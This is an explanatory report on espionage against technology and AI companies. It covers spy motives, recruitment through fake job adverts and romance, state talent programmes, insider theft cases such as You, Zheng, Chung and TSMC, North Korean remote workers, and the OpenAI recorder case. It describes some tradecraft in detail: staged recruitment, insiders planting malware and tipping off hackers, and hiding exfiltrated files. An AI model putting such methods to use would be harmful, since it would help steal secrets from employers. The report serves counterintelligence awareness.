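Money was the most common motive in most counts of Cold War cases. Taylor and Snow's *Cold War Spies* found that it was the main motive in 55.4 per cent of cases, including those of people whom police arrested before they had received anything. Katherine Herbig's 2008 study of American spies for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre, found that money became a less common motive after the Cold War. Before 1990, 77 of the spies in its database had acted solely or mainly for money and 22 for ideology. Of the 37 since 1990, 10 had acted mainly for money and 17 out of ideology or allegiance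 to a foreign power or cause, according to The Washington Times (2008). The later spies were more often naturalised citizens with ties abroad. Herbig cautioned that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend, and even 37 is a small number.

A Swedish study of about 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe found that more than half had received money, and that their motives broadly fitted the four-part list, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. Their average age was 48. Nordic Defence Sector's account of the study adds discontent with an employer as a motive, which fits the list only loosely, under ego. A third of the spies worked with somebody else, such as a partner or colleague.

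People who are paid for spying don't always do it for the money, and the sums are often small. Of 115 Americans caught in espionage cases, 51 received nothing and another 30 received $10,000 or less. All these figures describe people who got caught, and payments make people easier to catch. The figures also come largely from cases about government and military secrets. A well-paid AI researcher may care less about a few thousand dollars than about recognition or the chance to run a laboratory.

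Burkett objects that MICE reduces sources to their weaknesses and explains little of what they do once they have started. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 planning to make a single sale, for $50,000, to avoid bankruptcy. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, paid him and then told him that the KGB could protect him only if it knew which of its own people might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Debt explains why he went to the embassy, but not why he wrote the list, since nobody at that meeting had offered to pay him more for it.

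Coercion has the weakest record of the four. Blackmailed sources tend to be resentful and do as little as they can. Burkett writes that CIA training discourages coercion.

Burkett proposes replacing MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople and fundraisers get others to say yes. Several of them fit the GE case. People feel they should return a favour (reciprocation), and the engineer had accepted a paid trip. They defer to authority, which a provincial science association and a university can both supply. They want to act in line with what they have already done (commitment and consistency), so someone who has given a lecture is more likely to share a document, and then a directory. They are readier to help someone they like (liking). They also take their cue from what others do (social proof), and a speaker programme suggests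 that respectable colleagues have already accepted. Finally, an offer seems more valuable when it may soon lapse (scarcity).

The evidence for these principles comes mostly from experiments with minor requests. In Cialdini's example, a Boy Scout offered him a five-dollar circus ticket, then a one-dollar chocolate bar, and sold him two bars he did not want. Agreeing to spy is a far more serious decision because it could lead to prison. The six principles are also broad enough to explain almost any successful recruitment after the event, and Burkett does not compare successful recruitments with failed ones.

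Still, money or a grievance may explain why a person is open to an offer, but the principles describe something MICE leaves out, which is how small steps can lead that person from a harmless favour to a crime. A security officer who relies on MICE will look for debts, grudges and secrets, and Davis mentions none of these in the engineer's case. A colleague who asked about the pattern of contact could have noticed the free trip, the new acquaintance and the requests for a little more each time.

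### Recruitment through job adverts

In a joint warning on 3 June 2026, the security services of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) accused China's military intelligence of placing job adverts and waiting for people with useful access to apply (MI5, *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin*, 2026). The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that there have been thousands of such adverts. This method takes less effort than that of earlier online recruiters, who mostly wrote to their targets first, as Chen wrote to the GE engineer.

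The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes the process from the applicant's side. An advert for a defence or foreign policy analyst appears on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork. The employer claims to be a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm based outside China, but it is a cover company for Chinese intelligence. The recruiters rank the CVs by each applicant's likely access to sensitive information, so the applications save them much of the work of finding and assessing potential sources.

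Any interview takes place online, and the interviewer hides their identity. They may ask about the applicant's government contacts, or ask serving military personnel about their unit's activities or home base. The recruiter then asks for a trial report on a subject such as international trade or China's relations with another country. An applicant could write it honestly from public sources, and many consultancies do set written tests.

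The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information, and at some point moves the conversation from the job site, where staff might spot a pattern, to an encrypted messaging app. Each report earns the writer between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, and the recruiter offers more for more sensitive material. The money often arrives through a payment service or in cryptocurrency, from an account in the name of somebody the writer has never met.

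The applicant may never learn who the client is. According to Canada's guidance, recruiters sometimes conceal their affiliation so that the source can plausibly deny knowing it. This also makes it easier for the source to continue, because no one ever asks them to spy for China.

Canada lists warning signs that an applicant can check: an "expert" post that requires little experience, a company with no physical address and hardly any history, a profile that pairs a senior job title with a photo of someone very young, and a promise of higher pay for "non-public information". Only the last comes close to proving bad intent, since real start-ups can show the other signs too. A better test is to ask for the client's name and basic details about the employer, and see what the answer is.

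Many of the people at risk hold no secrets in the formal sense. The bulletin includes academics, journalists and freelance writers among them, and argues that unclassified details can be combined with more sensitive reporting. American espionage cases offer some support for this. The share of offenders with no security clearance when they spied rose from 18 per cent in the earliest group of cases to 43 per cent in the most recent. Over a third of those without clearance had an accomplice with access to classified material, so a person with no secrets may still be worth recruiting for the people they know.

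The adverts in the bulletin seek policy and defence analysts, and the agencies did not report any aimed at AI engineers. But the method would transfer easily to them. The British aviation expert in McCallum and Wray's address went through much the same sequence. An AI researcher might receive an offer to write a market report on training methods, and would struggle to distinguish it from the many real offers.

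The services say they have identified people who did this work, and that some lost their jobs or clearances or faced prosecution. But the bulletin names nobody, so outsiders cannot judge how often the adverts succeed. The Record reported that China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated" and described the Five Eyes as the world's largest intelligence network. That description may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the adverts exist.

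### Romantic approaches

A honey trap is the use of sex or romance to obtain information or gain a hold over someone. In the Cold War the aim was often blackmail. Burkett mentions the Soviet "sparrow squads", which tried to catch officials in adultery or in homosexual relationships that would have ended their careers. But a relationship can be useful to an intelligence service without any threat, because a partner hears about work, meets colleagues and has reasons to be near phones and papers.

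A recruiter rarely begins by asking for secrets, according to Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). The approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. O'Neill's warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. Several of these signs are also common in ordinary relationships, and by the time anyone raises a concern, the target may be too attached to listen.

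On 2 December 2026 The New York Times reported that AI companies were facing more of these approaches. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises one case from the newspaper's report. Earlier that year, a woman approached an engineer in Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. Something "felt off" to him and he reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

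If Google was right, the approach failed early, for a reason Burkett's principles would predict. A shared home town can make someone like you, but the detail was too convenient. The public does not know what led Google to its conclusion or whom the woman might have been working for. The Times found that the threat to American AI firms came from Russia, Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China.

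A member of Google's security team also estimated, without giving a starting number, that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all issued advice to staff on such risks during 2026, and employees who have just been warned about strangers in hotel bars are more likely to report one. Approaches may have increased because AI secrets have become more valuable, but the estimate doesn't separate a rise in approaches from a rise in reporting.

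### The Jensen Huang affair

The best-known allegation concerns Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In early November 2026 he admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at the data-centre company Megaspeed. According to press reports that Ma summarises, US officials believe that the MSS recruited her and that surveillance revealed she was passing information to Beijing. On 5 November three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, a phrase that repeats the press reports without adding evidence.

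Jensen Huang told House committee leaders in a written statement on 1 December that he did not believe she was a spy. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Nvidia's board investigated and does not think the affair compromised national security or company secrets. Huang had resigned over the scandal, but the board reinstated him on 23 November and, citing input from the US government, said his return posed no risk to national security, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

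US intelligence agencies warned about the relationship, yet Jensen Huang kept his access to President Trump and senior officials. Different parts of the government may have disagreed about the evidence, or only about whether to act on it.

Nobody has proved that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, that a service arranged the affair, or that any Nvidia secret passed through it. Even if US officials are right about her ties to the MSS, the relationship could have been genuine, and an executive in the data-centre business has commercial reasons to know the head of Nvidia. The information she allegedly passed on might not have concerned his company. CBS News' *Honey traps* (2026) describes him as "allegedly duped by a honey trap", which implies a plan that no public evidence has established.

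Isackson (2026), in *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble*, takes the doubt much further, arguing that habitual deception in business, intelligence and the media makes it nearly impossible for ordinary readers to separate fact from fiction. Jensen Huang himself confirmed the affair, but the claim of espionage rests on officials' descriptions of surveillance that outsiders cannot examine. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026), and lawmakers signalled that their own investigation would continue.

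## Employees who take secrets, and workers placed to take them

Many insiders decide on their own to take an employer's files, or agree to a request from abroad because it fits what they already wanted to do. Some leave with the files, usually to start a company or join a competitor. Others stay in their jobs and supply a foreign sponsor with information for years. A few are hired under a false identity.

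An employee who leaves with stolen files takes only what exists at the time. The files may cover a whole project, because copying one takes little more effort than copying a single file, but they soon become outdated. AI training methods improve so quickly that files two years old may describe methods needing several times as much computing as the current ones. The employee's own skill stays useful for longer, and it makes the files more useful because the employee can explain them. Hao Zhang, an engineer who took trade secrets about wireless filters to Tianjin University, had suggested to an official there that he first stay in his American job long enough to "master the technology", according to Tromblay.

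An employee who stays in the job can send updates, answer questions about earlier deliveries and look for a particular document on request, which is why Tromblay considers such people uniquely damaging. But their information is only as current as the projects they work on, and they risk detection with every delivery.

A worker with a false identity has to take whatever job is offered, often a junior one, and can rarely choose the project. The employer may discover the deception within weeks. But an organisation that places such workers can try hundreds of companies at once and lose little when one worker is caught.

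### How a talent programme works

A talent programme is a state scheme that pays experts abroad to bring their work or knowledge to the sponsoring country. The best known is China's Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008. Applicants, often with a Chinese company or university as host, describe their expertise and how it would benefit China. Successful applicants sign a contract with the host. In 2019 a US Senate subcommittee examined some of these contracts and found that several barred recruits from disclosing the terms or from ending the arrangement without the Chinese side's permission.

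The applicant also has to prove the expertise. An academic can do this with published papers, but an industrial engineer's best work is usually in documents that belong to the employer. The programme accepted Yu Long, who worked at the United Technologies Research Center in the United States, after he expressed interest in 2013. Tromblay writes that the Chinese side asked Long for documents to support the claims in his application, and that he had obtained these through his job. In November 2014 US authorities arrested Long after he tried to fly to China with restricted papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets.

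The rewards can be generous. *United States v. You*, an appeal court opinion (Boggs, 2023), lists what national and provincial grants offered the chemist Xiaorong You and her Chinese business partner. They received roughly $150,000. The grants also promised four years of salary support, a laboratory, research money, a home, a car and help with the move. This support may matter more than the cash to somebody who wants to found a company.

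Most of this is lawful. An engineer may move to China, accept a grant and use skills gained in a career abroad. Keeping the grant secret from an employer may break a contract or a conflict-of-interest rule, and taking the employer's files is theft. The programme's weakness is that it rewards applicants for bringing valuable technology, and officials don't necessarily check who owns it. Barry Naughton, an economist who testified for the prosecution at Xiaorong You's trial, said that the Chinese government would rather acquire technology legally. But he said an applicant could win a grant with technology that belonged to somebody else, because officials put China's economic interests above a foreign company's property rights.

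Tromblay describes Thousand Talents as an inducement to espionage. That is fair for the cases that reached court, but those cases involve a small share of the recruits. In 2019 The New York Times reported that 600 recruits worked for American companies, and US prosecutors have charged only a handful of company employees. Some thefts must have gone undetected, though nobody knows how many, and membership alone is weak evidence that a person has stolen anything.

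After American investigators began scrutinising the programme, China removed a list of its members from the internet, and references to the programme disappeared. Tromblay names the National High-end Foreign Experts Recruitment Plan as its replacement. According to its application guide, the plan recruits, among others, people in senior positions at "internationally renowned companies and institutions". In 2023 Reuters reported on another successor, Qiming, which the industry ministry oversees and which recruits in fields that include semiconductors. Tromblay interprets the change of name as a way to hide the same activity. China may also have wanted to protect recruits who had done nothing wrong from investigation, and outside observers could not tell the two motives apart.

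### Xiaorong You and the can coatings

Coca-Cola hired Xiaorong You in 2012 to test coatings for the inside of drinks cans. The industry wanted to replace coatings containing bisphenol A, a chemical with possible health risks. Six chemical companies had developed alternatives and shared the formulas with Coca-Cola under confidentiality agreements. She was one of only a few employees who could see the formulas. She took secrets belonging to seven owners, including her next employer. Together, the owners had spent nearly $120 million developing them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

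While still at Coca-Cola, she planned to set up a company in China with the Weihai Jinhong Group, a chemical firm. Her Thousand Talents application claimed that she had developed the world's "most advanced" coating technology of this kind and that it would break an international monopoly. But other companies had developed the formulas she took, and her role had been to test them. The programme either did not check who had developed them or did not object.

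In June 2017 Coca-Cola told her that it would lay her off in 60 days. Its network blocked her attempt to move the formulas to a personal drive, but she took them another way on her last night. She then signed a statement that she had kept no confidential information. Coca-Cola's controls had already detected one attempt by a departing employee with rare access. A thorough check of her account before she left might have caught the successful transfer.

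Her next employer, Eastman Chemical in Tennessee, acted faster. She copied company files in June 2018, when she knew she might lose that job too, and Eastman fired her the following day. Eastman knew about the download, so it asked for its information back, sent employees home with her to collect a portable drive, and later reported her to the FBI. The files were also in an online account, so collecting the drive could not recover every copy. Neither employer knew about the grants.

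Over the next few months she twice escorted Chinese company representatives and Weihai city officials to Italy, where they failed to persuade a coatings manufacturer to become a partner. The FBI arrested her in February 2019. In April 2021 a jury convicted her on every count, including economic espionage, and a judge later sentenced her to 14 years. The appeal court upheld the conviction in 2023 but threw out the sentence, because the judge had confused expected sales with expected profits when estimating the loss she intended to cause. The judge recalculated the loss and imposed the same 14 years and a $200,000 fine, as SuperTalk 92.9's *Woman sentenced to 14 years for stealing trade secrets from Eastman* reported.

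The state's role in this case was to provide funding. The Justice Department says that she and her partner received millions of dollars in Chinese government grants, far more than the $150,000 that Boggs cites. The larger figure may include money for the company as a whole. Nobody has shown that an official told her to take the formulas.

### Xiaoqing Zheng and the turbine seals

Xiaoqing Zheng joined GE's power division in New York State in 2008 and worked on seals for steam turbines. The Thousand Talents program selected him in 2012. In 2014, Tromblay writes, GE's security staff learned that he had copied 19,020 files from a work computer to a portable drive. GE kept him on and promoted him in 2015, according to the opinion in his appeal, *United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024).

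In January 2016 Zheng told GE, on a conflict-of-interest form, that he and his brothers had registered a small company in China to supply parts for civil aircraft engines. GE replied more than nine months later that there did not immediately appear to be a conflict, but warned him to be extremely careful not to use its proprietary information. That answer was reasonable if the form was complete. GE could have checked this on public websites, where its staff later found that he was working on the same types of technology for Chinese organisations.

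By then Zheng was helping to run two Chinese businesses. He held 45 per cent of one, and Zhaoxi Zhang, his nephew by marriage, held about 55 per cent, according to the indictment by the U.S. Department of Justice (2019). The two men sought money and land from provincial and city leaders. In one application, which it at least prepared for submission, the company estimated that its aircraft-seal project would cost about 620 million yuan and said that such seals would fill a gap in China's technology. During the same period, Zheng sent GE design files to himself and to Zhang.

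GE began a serious inquiry only after a tip from the FBI. In November 2017, during what Nardini describes as an unrelated investigation, agents learned that Zheng had lectured at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the university that Xu used to approach the other GE engineer. GE then found that Zheng had more than 400 encrypted files on his computer. Its head of cyber security had never seen an employee do this. The company secretly installed monitoring software, which about three weeks later, on 5 July 2018, recorded Zheng disguising 40 files as an ordinary picture and emailing it to himself. He flew to China the next day, and the FBI arrested him on 1 August, after his return.

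In March 2022 the jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on seven others. He received two years in prison and a $7,500 fine (Taipei Times, 2023), and he lost his appeal in August 2024. Zhang has remained in China.

Zheng argued that he had meant, at most, to benefit himself, and that the prosecution had not shown that a government sponsored or coordinated any spying. The appeal court replied that the law does not require government sponsorship or coordination. His case therefore fits the system of published goals and rewards described earlier, in which a local government can finance a business built on stolen designs without knowing where the designs came from.

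### Dongfan Chung and the sponsor's requests

The evidence of state direction is much stronger in the case of Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer at Rockwell and then at Boeing, which bought Rockwell's space division in 1996. He spent most of his career analysing stresses in the space shuttle's forward fuselage, and held a secret clearance from 1973 to 2002.

Chung made the first contact in 1979, when he wrote to a professor in Harbin that he wished to contribute to China's modernisation. He enclosed or promised nothing more sensitive than course materials, a book and magazine articles. By 1985 Chinese aviation organisations were sending him specific requests. An aircraft factory in Nanchang gave him a list of questions about how to calculate the working life of aircraft and helicopters, and he later sent the answers he had been unable to give during a visit. *United States v. Chung* (Graber,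 2011), the appeal court's opinion, also describes a 1987 letter from Gu Weihao, an aviation industry official. Gu asked for help with an airliner and the space shuttle and offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou. He suggested cover stories for the trip, including an invitation from an art academy to Chung's wife, whom Chung could accompany. Gu also told him to pass information through Chi Mak, an engineer at a naval contractor.

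Unlike a departing employee, Chung could answer the sponsor's follow-up questions and keep looking for information. Before a trip to China in 2002, he downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications from a restricted Boeing database. He covered identifying details on many of them and spent months indexing the collection.

Boeing laid Chung off in September 2002, when he declined to move to Texas, but brought him back as a contractor the next year to help investigate the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Federal agents identified him in 2005 from his name in Chi Mak's address books, not from a warning by Boeing. They then searched his rubbish and found company documents hidden in newspapers, and in September 2006 they found about 300,000 pages in and under his house. Boeing reserved the right to search employees' cars and belongings, but if Chung had collected the pages at a steady rate since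 1973, he would have taken only about 36 per working day, too few to stand out in a bag check.

*U.S. v. Chung* (2009), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, calls Chung an agent of China for over thirty years. The surviving letters support a shorter period in which China actively directed him. The explicit requests date from the 1980s, Gu wrote that he had retired in 1992, and no direct evidence shows that Chung delivered the shuttle specifications to anyone on his later trips. Chung said he was collecting material for a book and that a supervisor had allowed him to take documents home. The trial judge did not believe him, and the appeals court found it reasonable to infer that somebody in China still wanted the work done.

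In 2009 the judge, sitting without a jury, convicted Chung of economic espionage and of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other charges. It was the first trial conviction under the part of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 that covers theft to benefit a foreign government. He was sentenced to 15 years and eight months in prison, and the appeal court upheld the sentence in 2011. Prosecutors charged only six of the documents as trade secrets, four about a shuttle antenna and two about the Delta IV rocket. The page count therefore greatly exaggerates the number of secrets prosecutors proved he had, though the other documents could still have been sensitive or useful.

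### Chip-industry cases in 2025 and 2026

The best known of several recent insider cases in the chip industry had no proven state sponsor. It concerned the 2-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, then the company's most advanced production method. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files, which he photographed, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, sent him material between May 2024 and June 2025, using the account of a colleague who knew nothing about it.

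The information was meant to help Tokyo Electron win equipment orders. A supplier that knows a customer's test results can tune its machines to them, so the information was immediately useful without anyone copying the whole process. After Chen Li-ming left the company, friends who still worked there kept his information current for almost two years.

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years and Chen Wei-chieh to six, under laws that included the National Security Act. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected their appeals on 30 July, making the sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). Two of the colleagues received three and two years and did not appeal. A Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence (謝, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, 2026). The use of a national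 security law reflects how important the technology is to Taiwan, although on the published facts this was industrial espionage for a company.

A separate TSMC case may have involved a state. On 20 July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. James (2026) reported in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with links to the Chinese military. These are still allegations, and a link between the network and the military would not by itself prove who wanted these documents.

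A Rotterdam court convicted German Aksenov, a Russian engineer who had worked for the chipmaker NXP and for ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Prosecutors had accused him of selling manuals and technical documents from both companies and from a start-up called Mapper, and sought a four-year prison sentence, according to NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025). On 10 July 2025 the court sentenced him to three years for computer intrusion and for illegally providing technical assistance to Russia. It found that he had shared files on chip manufacturing online between January 2023 and August 2024, but acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia and of taking payment, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

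Dutch intelligence had reported contact between Aksenov and an employee of a Russian intelligence service, according to the Dutch technology publication Computable. Aksenov denied being a spy (Reuters, *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files*, 2025). His conviction did not establish whether he was one, because sanctions law forbids such help to any recipient in Russia, whether or not they work for the state. He had two weeks to appeal, and no appeal ruling appears to have been published.

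The defence that the files were out of date did not help him. Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025) quotes the judges as saying that even old files could greatly help a country whose own knowledge lagged far behind. This makes it harder to estimate how long stolen material stays useful. A manual containing nothing new to TSMC could still save a Russian factory years of work, if the factory could get the machines and materials the manual calls for.

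### North Korean remote workers

North Korea has placed thousands of workers in foreign technology companies under false identities. Most are genuine programmers living in China or Russia, and they apply for remote jobs with stolen or borrowed identities and invented work histories. An accomplice in the employer's country may receive the work laptop and keep it connected at home, so that the worker abroad seems to be logging in locally. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, received eight and a half years in prison in July 2025 for running such an operation. The Justice Department said her operation used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

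That comes to about $55,000 per company, which looks much more like wages than the price of valuable technology. Other evidence also suggests that the aim is income. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that such workers earned North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year. In an indictment of 14 North Koreans that December, US prosecutors alleged that managers had ordered workers to earn at least $10,000 a month each. A state under sanctions needs foreign currency. A competent programmer can supply it for months without attracting attention, but stealing files puts that income at risk.

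Some workers have stolen files anyway. The same indictment alleges that several took source code and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. In January 2025 the FBI warned that workers were copying company code to personal accounts. Extortion is still a way of making money, and it tends to happen when the job is ending, with no more wages to protect. The FBI acknowledged that ordinary software developers do this kind of copying too, so it is not enough on its own to establish a worker's purpose.

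The clearest evidence of technology theft comes from charges that US prosecutors announced in June 2025 over a scheme that had placed workers at more than 100 American companies. They alleged that in early 2024 an accomplice abroad used a company laptop to take technical data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files were marked as subject to American arms-export controls. Such data would obviously interest North Korea's weapons engineers, but the charges did not establish that it reached them or that anyone had chosen the contractor for its technology. Workers applied to so many companies that some were likely to end up near military secrets by chance.

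## How a person on site opens the way for recording, hacking and surveillance

An employee can help a foreign intelligence service without taking any files. A hacker abroad can search a company's servers, but cannot hear a meeting in a room without a connected microphone, read a laptop screen in a café, or reach a computer that the company keeps off the internet. Someone inside or near the building can do these things, or install equipment for others to use. An employee may also learn that the company has discovered an intrusion and warn the people behind it.

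This arrangement puts the person on site at more risk than the hackers, who can stay in a country that will not extradite them. The person on site appears on security cameras, and the police can arrest them. Three American prosecutions show different versions of this arrangement, though none has produced a verdict.

### The turbofan case

On 30 October 2018 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of ten people over the theft of jet-engine technology. Two of them, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, were officers in the Jiangsu department of the Ministry of State Security, like Xu Yanjun. The others were five alleged members of a hacking team, a friend of one of the hackers, and two employees of a French aerospace manufacturer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*.

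The French company was working with an American partner to develop a turbofan, the type of engine that powers most airliners. It had an office in Suzhou, in Jiangsu province. Between January 2010 and May 2015, the group allegedly broke into the French company and into firms in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine. Dark Reading's *Chinese Intel Agents Indicted for 5-Year IP Theft Campaign* reports that the indictment covers 13 companies in all.

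A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time, and China's C919 airliner relied on foreign engines. Prosecutors say the stolen data could have let Chinese firms build the same or a similar engine without paying for most of the research (OODA Loop's *U.S. Charges Chinese Intelligence Officers for Jet Engine Data Hack* (2018)). When it announced the charges, the Justice Department did not say how much data the group obtained or whether the state-owned company received any of it.

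One office allegedly ran both the hackers and the insiders. Zha oversaw the operation and recruited company employees, while Chai dealt with Liu Chunliang, who coordinated the hackers. The security company CrowdStrike described a similar division of work in 2019, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. CrowdStrike's account draws partly on the indictment, so it is not fully independent.

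On 25 January 2014 Tian Xi, who worked in the Suzhou office, allegedly received malware from a Jiangsu officer and put it on a company computer as instructed. By then the hackers had been attacking the engine's makers for four years. They may have needed Tian to infect a machine they could not reach from outside, though the Justice Department does not give the reason.

Gu Gen was the Suzhou office's head of information technology and security. On 26 February 2014, a month after Tian's alleged act, foreign police told the company that it had malware on its systems. Prosecutors say Gu warned the group, and that Chai and Liu had an internet domain deleted the same day because it connected the malware to an account the group controlled. Gu could tell the group that the police were involved while there was still time to remove evidence. Without an insider, the group might have noticed only that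 the malware had stopped responding. A company can hardly investigate a breach like this without its head of IT, who knows the systems and controls the records.

Prosecutors still charged both men, so the deletion did not hide everything. But the group's hacking attempts continued for more than a year, until a parts maker in Oregon found and removed the group's malware. The attempts ended about four months before the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi Jinping, so the case is not evidence that China broke it.

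The indictment also alleges that one of the hackers, Zhang Zhang-Gui, gave the group's malware to his friend Li Xiao, who used it and other malware to attack a San Diego technology company for more than a year and a half. The Justice Department says the two men did this for their own criminal ends. If so, finding a state's malware on a network does not prove that the state ordered the attack.

Unlike the charges against Xu, the turbofan charges remain untried, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

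### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and the company concluded it had been there about two days. OpenAI told the FBI and dismissed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, as Lacsina reported in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at the company since July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

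According to the US Department of Justice, executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, business deals and the company's dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter it or attend those meetings, but cameras recorded him near it on several dates before the discovery. Prosecutors say he also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. On 5 October, after OpenAI found the recorder, he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

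If this evidence holds up in court, it would connect Alfozan to the recorder but not show whom the recordings were for. The contents were encrypted, and no public evidence shows that a recording reached anyone else.

Senior officials nevertheless presented the arrest as a matter of foreign espionage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Alfozan faces a much narrower charge, one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

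In the argument over bail, prosecutors said that Alfozan had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project. In May 2026 this person allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and he replied "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest.

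Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and infant son. When the airline cancelled their flight, a member of the Saudi military booked them on another, to Qatar. The defence replied that this man was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to come back. Alfozan's lawyer had earlier called the allegations "wholly out of character" and described Alfozan's own ticket as "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

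A job offer from abroad is lawful, and Saudi Arabia has been hiring AI engineers openly. The messages would point to a motive only if other evidence linked the job to the recorder. They were more clearly relevant to whether the engineer would flee. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that he would not return to court and ordered him held without bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Tse was also troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover any bond, which he compared to a blank cheque.

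Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had asked again for his release, saying that prosecutors admitted they had "found no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors had answered that the request wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

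Alfozan was to pay half of the bond himself, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay at his home in Northern California. The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

After almost seven weeks of investigation, prosecutors had not persuaded Tse that there was a case for espionage. The ruling did not decide whether Alfozan planted the recorder, and prosecutors could still add charges if they find more evidence.

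### The surveillance of defence-company employees

Prosecutors have charged Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen, with acting for a foreign government. He never worked for the company he allegedly watched, and apparently never entered its offices. The indictment, filed on 17 November 2026, does not name the company but describes it as a large American technology and defence business whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, understands it to be Palantir.

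D'iu travelled from Turkey to Mexico in June 2026 and asked on a Russian-language Facebook page for help getting into the United States, according to CP24's *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026). He then crossed the border illegally. Prosecutors say people on the messaging app Telegram had recruited him and that they sent him money, equipment and instructions.

His alleged task was to go to a coffee shop near the company's Palo Alto office, identify employees among the customers and photograph their laptop screens. He was also told to place a laptop at chosen spots near the company to gain access to its networks, as Miller reported in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. The company had much less control over who sat behind its staff at a café than over who entered its building.

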